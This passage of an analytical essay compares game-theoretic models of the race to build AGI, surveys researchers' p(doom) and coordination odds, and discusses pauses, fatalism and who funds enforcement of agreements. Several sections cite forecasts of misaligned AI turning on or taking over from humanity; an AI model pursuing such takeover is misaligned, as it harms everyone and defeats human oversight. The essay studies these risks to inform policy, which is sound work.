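In both of these models, a large enough danger stops the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the race continues however large the danger is. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and is best known for its "suicide region", the range of cases in which rivals deploy a system even though they expect to end up worse off for doing so.

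Two rivals can deploy AGI, and the first to do so is the leader. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the leader gets a prize V and the follower nothing. Otherwise each suffers a loss D. The leader also pays a cost I. Their expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

A player prefers to lead whenever the payoff from leading is greater than the payoff from following. The term with D appears in both payoffs and cancels, leaving πV > I, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice between leading and following.

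A numerical example allows a comparison with Roussel and colleagues' result. If the prize is 1, the chance of safety is 85 per cent, the loss from catastrophe is 10 and the leader's cost is 0.05, the leader expects −0.70 and the follower −1.50, so both want to lead. The two equal states in the first row of the table would both pause if the loss from catastrophe were the same.

A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Then D no longer cancels, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more attractive leading becomes, because the player believes it is saving everyone from a careless rival. Tan calls this the saviour's trap. Alexander's Gardener can lead to the same reasoning.

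Tan's calculation leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, which is worth 0 to each player. Because 0 is better than −0.70, a player who expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. Tan explicitly assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model the decision to start racing rather than a race already under way.

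But Tan's own discussion of monitoring shows that, even during a race, the leader can go back to weighing the whole risk of catastrophe if reliable monitoring proves that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The cancellation therefore depends on the belief that a rival is about to deploy, which evidence can change.

Tan proposes two other ways to stop the race. One is to share the prize, such as through a treaty that redistributes the winner's gains. In the numerical example, the follower's share would have to be about 49 per cent. The other is to make whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a deposit of twice D. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit that large if the disaster were global ruin, but thinks that smaller deposits would help, especially against disasters that people survive.

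### Racing as the only equilibrium

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also from December 2025, Dasdan (2026) argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each developer either restrains itself or accelerates. Dasdan's theorem mainly assumes that each developer does better by accelerating, whatever the others do, and that all of them prefer universal restraint to universal acceleration. It follows that if the game is played once, the only equilibrium is universal acceleration. Dasdan has checked the proof by computer, so the open question is whether the premises are true of AI.

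Dasdan argues that both premises are plausible but says that the paper does not establish them. The argument for the first is that a developer who accelerates while others hold back gains a decisive lead, and one who holds back while others accelerate becomes obsolete. The argument for the second is that an unsafe system would threaten the winner too, so much that winning might be worth less than nothing. The second argument can undermine the first. If winning is worth less than nothing because the system is unsafe, a developer has no reason to accelerate when the others hold back, and the first premise fails. Both premises hold only if the shared risk is big enough to make everyone regret the race but too small to deter anyone from trying to win it.

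When the game is repeated, restraint can survive even if both premises hold, through the same threat of retaliation as among Ostrom's herders. Dasdan's version allows for cheating that goes undetected, and the threat is enough if

ψd/(1 − d) ≥ G/v,

where G is what a developer gains by cheating once, v is how much better universal restraint is than universal acceleration, ψ is the chance that others detect the cheating, and d is the discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with which this discussion began (10 for mutual restraint, 12 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing), G is 2 and v is 9. A discount factor of 0.5 then requires a detection rate of only 22 per cent. If racing alone paid 100, even certain detection would not be enough with a discount factor of 0.9.

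In November 2026, Dasdan withdrew an earlier claim that the conditions prove the bad outcome will persist. Dasdan now treats persistence as a hypothesis and writes that uniqueness is "a statement about equilibria, not a prediction that behavior must follow it". The correction turned a paper that many readers could take for a forecast of failure into a diagnosis.

### Where the disagreement comes from

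Roussel and colleagues and Tan disagree about whether one party can reduce the risk of catastrophe by holding back alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if two equal states both race and 12.3 per cent if one of them pauses, a reduction of 2.7 percentage points, because the cautious state sometimes wins anyway. A state multiplies that reduction by the harm a catastrophe would do, so if the harm is great enough, it outweighs any prize. In Tan's model, pausing alone doesn't reduce the risk, so a worse catastrophe gives a party no more reason to pause.

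In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm reduces the risk by slowing down, but a firm that is level with a racing rival does not, since the rival pushes the frontier forward regardless. Even a firm that cannot reduce the risk alone may have reason to slow down if its rival will slow down in response. Tan's calculation leaves out this possibility.

Dasdan's result comes from assuming that acceleration is each player's best choice whatever the others do, whereas the other models derive each player's best choice from the risk and the prize. Fudenberg and Koh's firms fit Dasdan's description of the equilibrium only if racing is also the better choice against a pacing rival. In their model, racing is no longer the better choice against such a rival once the hazard reaches the lower cutoff.

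The models therefore make opposite predictions about a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that humanity survives. If it convinced everyone that the danger was greater than they had thought, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be more likely to pace, and the states in Roussel and colleagues' model would be more likely to pause. Tan expects no direct effect, and faster racing from players who trust only themselves, unless the accident persuades governments to impose liability or share the prize. Roussel and colleagues cite the expert warnings of 2023, which governments followed with a summit and new safety institutes. Tan cites 2024 and 2025, when the United States and China accelerated while researchers warned of the danger. Governments can set up safety institutes while their countries accelerate, so neither observation refutes the other model.

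The models are similarly divided on transparency. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is harmful, because a team that knows a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. Those teams move only once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep moving, so transparency helps by letting them respond quickly to cheating. Tan expects both effects: monitoring eases the pressure to race while deployment is far off, but near the end a player who sees that it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore proposes combining monitoring with a shared prize.

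### How many firms, and how long a pause

In all of these models except Armstrong and colleagues', the number of players is fixed or does not affect the result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of firms. Each firm in its model divides resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

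A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is Tan's suicide region, but here it appears only in a crowded market, so reducing the number of firms could remove it.

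The same cutoff determines whether limits on computing power are a good idea. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. But in a market with few firms, they can also lower the risk, because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, so a limit on chips could do harm. Dziuda favours having fewer competitors, each with enough support to pursue both safety and speed. Such a policy would also suit the remaining companies, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

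A single firm has more influence in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model than in Tan's. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A cautious government project could have the same effect. The model also offers a self-interested reason for AI executives to ask for regulation while investing billions, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety.

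Even an agreement that the parties want may stop being an equilibrium without anyone cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause between a leader and a follower while computing power continues to grow. The follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, but only 5.7 months after two years of full compliance. If the proposed pause is 36 months, the last review at which the agreement can still hold comes around month 19. If safety research proceeds at a matching pace during the pause, that date moves to between month 25 and month 26.

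### The levers, model by model

The table lists the conditions under which restraint is possible in each model and the changes that would make it easier.

| Model | Players and choices | When restraint can hold | Levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams choose their precautions once | When skill counts for much more than risk-taking | Mergers between teams, less hostility, often less knowledge of capabilities |
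| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms set their speed continuously | When the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and safety is not too far behind | Faster safety research, early disclosure of internal progress |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states race or pause, once | When lost control costs more than 1.59 times a safe win (equal states, winner takes all, low uncertainty) | A smaller winner's advantage, trust between the states, wider recognition of the danger |
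| Tan | Two rivals decide whether to deploy first | When the follower shares in the prize or the deployer bears an extra cost | Prize-sharing, deposits, monitoring combined with prize-sharing |
| Dasdan | Many developers restrain themselves or accelerate | In repeated play, when detection is likely enough and the future matters enough | Better detection, or penalties that make acceleration unprofitable |
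| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms divide resources between speed and safety | Risk is lower with fewer firms | Consolidation, credible commitments, a cautious public project |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | A leader and a follower keep to a verified pause | Until about month 19 of a proposed 36 | Matching safety research during the pause |

The models do not show which row, or which region within a row, describes the actual race, because their results depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Even if Roussel and colleagues are right about a 15 per cent risk, the outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's example depends on how that risk is spread over time. If it is spread evenly over ten years, the hazard is 1.6 per cent a year, and the firms can only race. If it is spread over two years, the hazard is about 8 per cent a year, and both racing and pacing are possible. If it all falls in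 one year, the hazard is 16 per cent, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race. The profit rates in the example are also only illustrative.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate how much impatience, the risk that a racer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize each contribute to racing. Such estimates still depend on assumptions about how the technology will develop. The players' beliefs also matter more than the true figures, because a government that puts the harm from lost control at 1 will race even if the real harm is 10. Companies and states may be in different cases at the same time. Two American firms might be willing to pace each other at a hazard of 8 per cent a year while their government, afraid of losing to China, pushes them to go faster.

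## Does the defence hold if its proponents expect failure?

Nobody has measured the quantities on which these models depend, but many people who use trap arguments still give odds of disaster, some of them very high. This is awkward for the diagnostic defence, because a writer who describes the race as a trap with a way out, but gives humanity only a one-in-five chance of getting out, seems to be predicting failure.

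The odds became widely known in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe, which they call p(doom), at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine p(doom), and some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters.

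A single p(doom) also mixes the chance of disaster if the race goes on (race risk) with the chance that the parties agree on restraint and keep to it (coordination odds). Someone can believe that the race would almost certainly end in disaster and still expect governments to stop it in time. A trap argument bears mainly on the coordination odds, because it explains why restraint is hard. Race risk depends more on how hard it is to make a very capable AI safe.

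### The odds that proponents give

Alexander is fairly optimistic by the standards of this group. He puts the chance of doom at 20 per cent in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), a list of forecasts, down from about 33 per cent in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic. On Jim Rutt's podcast, Soares discussed the "geopolitical multipolar trap" and a treaty to end the race. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he explained how the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional that commits them to a race risk close to 100 per cent, but not to any coordination odds.

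The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Kokotajlo gave several separate odds in a podcast interview that month, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise.

Two other researchers worry about competition that continues after the first AGI arrives. Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, expects industries run by and for machines to crowd out the ones that keep people alive. David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes how people could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully served its operators. Duvenaud's odds come from Wiblin's summary of an interview in August 2025.

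| Who and when | Odds of what | Odds | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 (reported by Alexander) | Human extinction through AI | Over 90% | Overall |
| Critch, 2024 | Human extinction through AI by about 2050 | 85% | Overall |
| Duvenaud, August 2025 | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70–80% | Overall |
| Alexander, June 2026 | Doom from AI | 20% | Overall |
| Alexander, June 2026 | A well-designed US-China pause before it is too late to stop AI | 40% | Coordination odds |
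| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | AIs turning on people under current conditions | Over 50% | Race risk |
| *AI 2040* team, July 2026 | Plan A or something like it happening | 5–20% | Coordination odds |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Total catastrophe despite Plan A | About 15% | Risk with the lever |

The Yudkowsky figure is more than three years old and comes from Alexander, who wrote only that Yudkowsky "seems to think" it. Critch's 85 per cent is the sum of 35 per cent for losing control of one of the first AGIs and 50 per cent for the slower process afterwards. Critch therefore thought that even if humanity survived the arrival of AGI, it would still have about a 77 per cent chance of dying out (50 out of the remaining 65).

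An estimate of AI risk can double depending only on how the outcome is defined. Alexander's 20 per cent is the chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to. If they don't eliminate it, he puts the chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, such as under a regime with abhorrent values, at 30 per cent. Counting both brings the total to 44 per cent.

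The overall figures also do not measure how much of the pessimism is about coordination. Duvenaud's pessimism is partly about coordination. In the 80,000 Hours interview transcript, he says people can fail to coordinate even when "everyone can see that something bad is likely to happen", as when they see a world war brewing. But he also expects AI advisers to make coordination easier, and says it is not at all clear which tendency will be stronger in the long run.

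### High odds and strong levers

The law of total probability connects these different odds. Let q be the chance that the parties use some lever, such as a verified pause. Let a be the chance of disaster if they use it, and b the chance if they don't, which is the race risk. The overall chance of disaster is then

qa + (1 − q)b.

Using the lever would lower the chance of disaster by b − a. Two pessimists can agree on the overall chance of disaster but disagree completely about this difference.

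| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parties use the lever | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster if they use it | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of disaster if they don't | 90% | 83.3% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 83% | 83% |
| Leverage | 70 points | About 3 points |
| Overall chance if use of the lever rises to 30% | 69% | 82% |

In Case 1, the pessimist expects disaster because people will probably fail to use a lever that would work. In Case 2, the lever would hardly help even if people used it. A campaign that tripled the chance that people use the lever would lower the overall risk by 14 points in Case 1 and by less than one point in Case 2.

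High odds of failure are therefore compatible with the diagnostic reading. The pessimist in Case 1 makes both a diagnosis and a forecast and can defend both, but cannot honestly claim to be making only a diagnosis. Someone deciding what to do about the race learns little from this pessimist's p(doom) and much more from comparing the odds with and without the lever.

*What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by Hamamoto (2026), includes odds of this kind published by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Lifland estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) if the United States attempts each of several plans from early 2029. The chance is 72 per cent under Plan A and 25 per cent in a race at nearly full speed. The estimated risk of takeover is therefore 28 per cent with the lever, Plan A, and 75 per cent without it, so the leverage is 47 points.

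Five members of the team put the odds of Plan A happening at between 3 and 15 per cent, and of the race at between 25 and 50. (The July range of 5 to 20 per cent also covered plans similar to Plan A.) Options between these two include sabotaging China's programme, regulating at home, and having the leading company spend part of its lead on safety. Lifland gives these a 40 to 50 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover. Taking the midpoint of each range, and leaving out futures without an estimate, gives an overall takeover risk of about 61 per cent. On the group's figures, a takeover is therefore more likely than not, but every ten points of probability shifted from the race to Plan A would lower the risk by 4.7 points.

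Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the race and the options in between. Holding both views is reasonable because if making AI safe is harder than Lifland thinks, both the 28 and the 75 are too low, but the gap between them may change much less than either number.

Fatalism, in these terms, is the belief that nothing people do can change the odds, however high or low they are. Someone who gives an asteroid a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and thinks nobody could deflect it, is a fatalist about the asteroid. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would probably turn on people under current conditions, but he is not a fatalist, because he thinks changing those conditions would make that much less likely.

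### What a pause would cause, and what it would only indicate

The difference between a and b is a good guide to action only if the lever causes it. Patients whom doctors send home early tend to recover better than the others, but sending everybody home early would not help. "If a patient goes home early, the patient will probably do well" is true as an indicative conditional, a claim about what to expect on learning that a patient went home early. It is false as a causal conditional, a claim about what sending the patient home would bring about. "If the United States and China agree to a pause, we will probably survive" can also have either meaning.

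Alexander gives odds of both kinds. He gives a 15 per cent chance that, if the United States decided today to seek a pause with China, the talks would produce a well-designed one that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. China is behind and would gain from any delay, but it has a reputation as a difficult negotiating partner, the Trump administration might mishandle the talks, and leaders might not trust the schemes for checking compliance. Alexander means this estimate causally. He imagines the administration's attitude "magically changing" and excludes the frightening events that would be needed to change it in reality.

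The 40 per cent is an ordinary forecast of the chance that the two countries will agree on such a pause before the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. It can be higher than the 15 per cent, even though that figure already assumes American willingness, because Alexander's most likely date for the point of no return is around 2040. Before then, an AI disaster might frighten both governments, or Americans might elect a president who favours a pause.

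Alexander had settled on a 20 per cent chance of doom before he thought a pause was realistic. A 40 per cent chance of a pause would reduce that to 12 per cent (20 × 0.6) if a pause removed all the risk and was just as likely in dangerous worlds as in safe ones, but Alexander accepts neither assumption.

He thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that are safer anyway, because slow progress and early warning shots make it easier both for governments to agree and for researchers to get AI under control. An invented example shows how much this could mislead a forecaster. Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy or hard, and pausing has no effect. An easy world has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 60 per cent chance of a pause. A hard world has a 30 per cent chance of disaster and a 20 per cent chance of a pause. Overall, the chance of a pause is 40 per cent and the chance of disaster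 is 20 per cent, as in Alexander's figures. But disaster happens in only 15 per cent of the worlds that pause, compared with 23 per cent of those that don't, so a pause would be a sign of lower risk even though it did nothing to reduce it.

With the same two kinds of world, a pause that removed all the risk would lower the overall chance of disaster to 14 per cent, not 12, because pauses mostly happen where there is less risk to remove. A pause that halved the risk would lower it to 17 per cent.

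Alexander's other reason is that a pause would mostly delay the danger. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years, but a later disaster still counts as doom. Delay would make more difference to an estimate with a deadline, like Duvenaud's. Humanity could also destroy itself in other ways during the pause. For a 30-year pause, Alexander guesses a 5 per cent chance each for biological weapons, nuclear war and social decline. He still expects a pause to do more good than harm, partly because it might not last that long.

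Alexander concludes that the true risk is probably a few points above 20 per cent without a pause and a few points below it when a pause is possible, and rounds both to 20. If the two figures were 22 and 18, the risk in worlds that did pause would be 12 per cent, ten points lower than in worlds that didn't. The pause would account for fewer than ten of those points, since the worlds that paused would have been safer anyway. He admits that he may also be too attached to a number "with socially useful properties", one that sounds neither too high nor too low.

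Alexander thinks that work on alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want, can change the outcome more. He estimates that p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent alignment team that had years and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team in a hurry. He also puts the chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity would want to do so at 20 per cent, and thinks it would be 50 per cent if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encouraged. On these estimates, the extra effort companies already make lowers that chance by 30 percentage points.

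Selection could also make a pause look less useful than it is. People call ambulances to the worst accidents, so victims who travel by ambulance die more often than those who don't. Similarly, if governments agreed to pause only after something had gone badly wrong, the worlds that paused might be the more dangerous ones, even if pausing helped. Lifland's 47 points may instead overstate the benefit of Plan A, because an American government willing to attempt it would probably be more careful in other ways too.

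### The Idle Argument

Ancient philosophers called the thought "it will happen whatever we do" the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero gives an example in *On Fate*, written in 44 BC. If you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is your fate will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

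Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not reply that the future is open. He argued instead that some events are fated together. For example, you may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. Laius was fated to have a son, Oedipus, but he still had to sleep with a woman for that to happen. Similarly, if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent.

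The argument wrongly infers "you would recover whether or not you called a doctor" from "you will recover". You may recover only because you will call one. Similarly, "the race will end in disaster" does not imply that it would end in disaster if the parties used a lever, even if the forecaster is certain. Suppose that nobody will use the lever, and that the risk of disaster is 100 per cent without it and 20 per cent with it. Disaster is then certain, but using the lever would still reduce the risk by 80 percentage points.

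Reasoning of the form "whatever happens, this choice is better" is sound in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a player's choice cannot affect what its rival does. The Idle Argument has the same form, but there the outcome does depend on the choice. A developer who says "they will race whatever we do" may be making the same mistake as the patient in the Idle Argument if its rivals are watching and would respond to restraint, as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do.

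Chrysippus's reply allows that a patient who is going to die may die because no doctor treated them, but it doesn't help a patient who cannot reach a doctor.

### Where the defence fails

Naming a lever does little for the defence in Case 2 if the lever has only a small effect, because even a detailed and correct account of how it works then gives readers almost no reason to use it. The effects of real proposals vary enormously. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay Amodei had just announced in training Anthropic's next model postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a new model to improve later ones. On generous assumptions, Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two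 months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that this probably requires an international agreement.

These are estimates of delay, and a delay lowers the chance of disaster only if people use the time well. Small measures can also add up, or give companies practice for bigger ones. But a writer who forecasts disaster within a few years, and proposes only a measure that would postpone it by three days, has not answered the charge of fatalism.

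Even when the leverage is large, the defence can fail if nobody in the audience can affect the lever. A deal between the United States and China depends on two governments, and most people who read about it work for neither. *AI 2040* is aimed mainly at American policymakers, and Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Other readers can act too. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo asks engineers to build devices that could verify an agreement, and policy specialists to work for chip tracking and whistleblower protection. It remains unclear whether policymakers are free to act or are caught in traps of their own.

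Few readers can change the odds of a treaty by much, but the effect of a small change depends on the leverage. In Case 1, raising the chance of using the lever by one in 100,000 lowers the chance of disaster by seven in a million. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, that saves an expected 56,000 lives. The same effort in Case 2 saves fewer than 3,000. These estimates rest on guesses about tiny probabilities, and they are no use to a reader who cannot tell whether an action helps or harms. But they show that a reader can have a reason to act even if they cannot settle the outcome.

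The defence fails when a writer denies making a forecast but publishes one anyway. A diagnosis contains no probabilities, so a writer who puts the chance of disaster at 90 per cent must have got that number from somewhere else and cannot defend it by saying "I am only describing the incentives".

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids this mistake by labelling its work as prediction or recommendation. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a race to superintelligence and said they aimed for "predictive accuracy" and were not recommending the scenario. *AI 2040* is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The AI Futures Project also predicts what would happen after governments adopted Plan A, and it does not expect people to keep effective control of AI if the race continues. The odds of adoption are also published, so critics can challenge the recommendation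 and each forecast separately.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways in which AI could kill all or almost all humans, and presents them not as inevitable but "as possibilities that we can work to avoid". That would be true whether the odds were 5 per cent or the 85 per cent that Critch had given the year before, so readers who take "not inevitable" to mean "unlikely" will misunderstand how worried Critch is. Critch was more informative in 2024, giving the number and asking readers to treat it as a conditional forecast that they should change if they could.

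### Accepting a gloomy forecast

Pessimists are sometimes right, and people need accurate forecasts to decide how to divide their effort. A patient who learns that another round of treatment will probably fail may still choose it, or may prefer to spend the time at home. A doctor who gave a hopeful prognosis to keep the patient's spirits up would take away that choice.

For AI, the choice is partly between prevention (making an agreement more likely) and preparation (making a world without one less dangerous). Suppose that in Case 1 some safety research would lower the race risk from 90 to 85 per cent. Since there is a 90 per cent chance that the parties won't use the lever, this research would lower the overall risk by 4.5 points. A campaign for the lever would have to raise the chance of its use from 10 to over 16 per cent to achieve as much. If that chance were already 60 per cent, the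 same research would lower the overall risk by only 2 points, and a campaign could match it by raising the chance by about three points. So the case for preparation gets stronger as the odds of coordination get worse. An advocate who exaggerates the chance of a treaty to keep people hopeful draws effort away from work that would matter more if the treaty failed.

Kokotajlo expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time", and the AI Futures Project plans for failure as well as success. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without losing while trying to slow China down. Plan A includes arrangements for its own collapse. Computing power would keep growing during an agreement, so a race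 that resumed afterwards would go faster than the original. Kokotajlo therefore wants the data centres built under the deal to be destroyed if it breaks down.

Nobody can prepare for life after extinction, so preparation can only mean making AI safer while the race continues, or getting ready for a late chance to stop it. In 2023, Alexander recalled Milton Friedman's view that people change the world by preparing a plan and waiting for a crisis. On that view, someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely this year can still sensibly draft one.

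The case for accepting a gloomy forecast depends on its accuracy, which is hard to establish here. Alexander's list of estimates from 2023 runs from 2 per cent to Yudkowsky's figure of over 90. If those people meant the same thing by doom, they could not all have been well informed. Forecasts about coordination are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because anyone can see whether two governments sign an agreement and later keep it, while nobody would survive an extinction to confirm that it had been forecast correctly.

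People who are unsure of the odds can favour work that is useful either way, such as building hardware to verify an agreement. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo puts the hardware's initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, after which it would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If engineers built it now and the first talks failed, it would still be available for the next ones.

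## Who would change the incentives, if everyone is caught in them?

Hardware for verifying an AI agreement would benefit every company and country that wants the race to end, including those that paid nothing towards it, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. The same is true of hiring inspectors and punishing whoever breaks the rules. If self-interest keeps the parties racing, it should also keep them from building anything that would stop the race.

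The remedy for a collective dilemma is itself a shared good, so supplying it is a collective dilemma too. This second-order problem threatens the diagnostic reading more than pessimistic odds do, because an objector can accept the whole diagnosis, including its list of ways to change the incentives, and still predict that nobody will use them.

### Who punishes the strikebreakers?

Olson used selective incentives to explain how large groups ever manage to act together. These are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person helps. Strikers, for example, may ostracise anyone who goes to work. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that Olson had neglected to ask why anyone would supply the incentive. Ostracising a neighbour is unpleasant, and even strikers who stay on good terms with the strikebreaker benefit when others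 do it.

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom quotes the philosopher Jon Elster on the same difficulty. Elster argued that a selfish worker has no reason to punish people who stay out of the union, and that rewarding those who do punish leaves open who would pay for the rewards. The political scientist Robert Bates concluded that new rules are "subject to the very incentive problems" they are meant to solve. He added that even in a trust game, where everyone would gain from some set of rules, the parties may fight over which set. In an AI race, the leader might want to freeze the present gap, while the follower wants to close it first.

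Ostrom breaks the difficulty into three puzzles: who draws up the rules, why anyone would believe a promise to keep them, and who checks that they are kept. Without monitoring, nobody can trust the promises, and without trustworthy promises there is no point in drawing up rules. She calls bringing in an outside enforcer sometimes a "sleight-of-hand solution", because theorists do not explain what would motivate the enforcer.

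Yet irrigators and herders have made rules, followed them and monitored each other. An argument that nobody can ever build an enforcement body would also rule out unions and police forces, which exist. On Oliver's analysis, the argument fails because supplying an incentive can take more or less effort or money than cooperating, so someone may gain from supplying it even when they wouldn't gain from cooperating. The objection holds only if getting people to supply incentives is as hard as getting them to cooperate, which depends largely on how much effort or money the incentives require.

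### A cheap fund and a costly one

In a simple example with ten AI developers, a developer that holds back gives up 5 and makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. Holding back therefore leaves it 4 worse off, whatever the others do. If all ten race, each earns 0, and if all ten hold back, each earns 5. An inspectorate that caught every racer and fined it more than 4 would make all of them hold back.

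Suppose the inspectorate costs 3 in total. A developer that expects nobody else to pay will pay all of it, because it ends up with 2 instead of 0, so an empty fund is not an equilibrium. The developer may still wait a while, hoping another will pay first.

Now suppose the inspectorate costs 20. If the developers split the bill equally, each pays 2 for a benefit of 5 and is better off by 3. But no developer will pay 20 alone to gain 5, so if the others pay nothing, each does best by paying nothing too, and an empty fund is an equilibrium. Even if a developer is asked only for its share of 2, it gains by paying only if that payment decides whether the inspectorate exists. It will keep the money if it puts the chance of that below 40 per cent (2 divided by 5).

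The developers could escape by agreeing that the fund returns all the money unless all ten pay. A developer that signs up then risks nothing, and one that refuses loses the 3 it would have gained. Ostrom's herders similarly made their contract depend on everyone's consent. But this gives each of the ten a veto, including any developer that would rather race or that hopes to win an exemption by holding out.

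A fine and a reward of the same size have the same effect on a developer's choice, but Oliver points out that they cost whoever runs the scheme very different amounts. Paying ten restrained developers more than 4 each would use up over 40 of the 50 they gain together. A fine that everybody avoids costs only the inspectors' wages. Punishment therefore suits cases that need everyone to cooperate, while rewards suit cases where a few contributors are enough. Oliver also warns that groups often punish unevenly, and that the resulting resentment can disrupt the cooperation they are trying to enforce.

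*Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, describes a laboratory experiment in which players built a sanction scheme through their own voluntary efforts. The players kept those efforts high when the cost was small relative to the benefits.

### Players who paid to punish

In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi reported an early experiment with 48 groups of four. Members could contribute to a common good and could also pay into a fund that fined whoever contributed least to that good. Those who trusted others least paid more into the fund than those who trusted them most. Yamagishi proposed that people who see the value of cooperation, but have given up on getting it voluntarily, will support a system that compels it. If he is right, pessimism about voluntary restraint can motivate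 people to help change the incentives.

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to be subject to sanctions. Gürerk's *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007) gives the details. In each of 30 rounds, each of the 84 players joined a group with sanctions or one without, received 20 units of money, and decided how much to put into the group's common project, which paid every member equally. Players in the group with sanctions then saw what each member had contributed, and could spend one unit to take three from another member or to give another member one.

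At first only 36.9 per cent of players chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than players in the other group (38.1 units on average, against 44.4). But some of them, about 13 per cent of all players, contributed at least 15 of their 20 units and paid to punish members who gave little. From the fifth round onwards, high contributors in this group earned more than free-riders in the other one. By the last round, 92.9 per cent of players had chosen the group with sanctions and were contributing an average of 19.4 units. The few players in the other group contributed nothing.

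A purely selfish player would have joined the group with sanctions, contributed enough to avoid punishment, and left the punishing to others. Instead, 62.9 per cent of the players always punished someone immediately after moving there. Punishing cost less as cooperation spread, because there were fewer offenders and more people to share the work. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7 per cent as much as those who did not. This supports Nintil's point that traps become much weaker if people are slightly less than perfectly selfish.

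In later versions, a group that could only reward its members performed poorly. Players who had seen the results of an earlier run were significantly less reluctant to join a group with punishment, and they wasted less on punishing each other.

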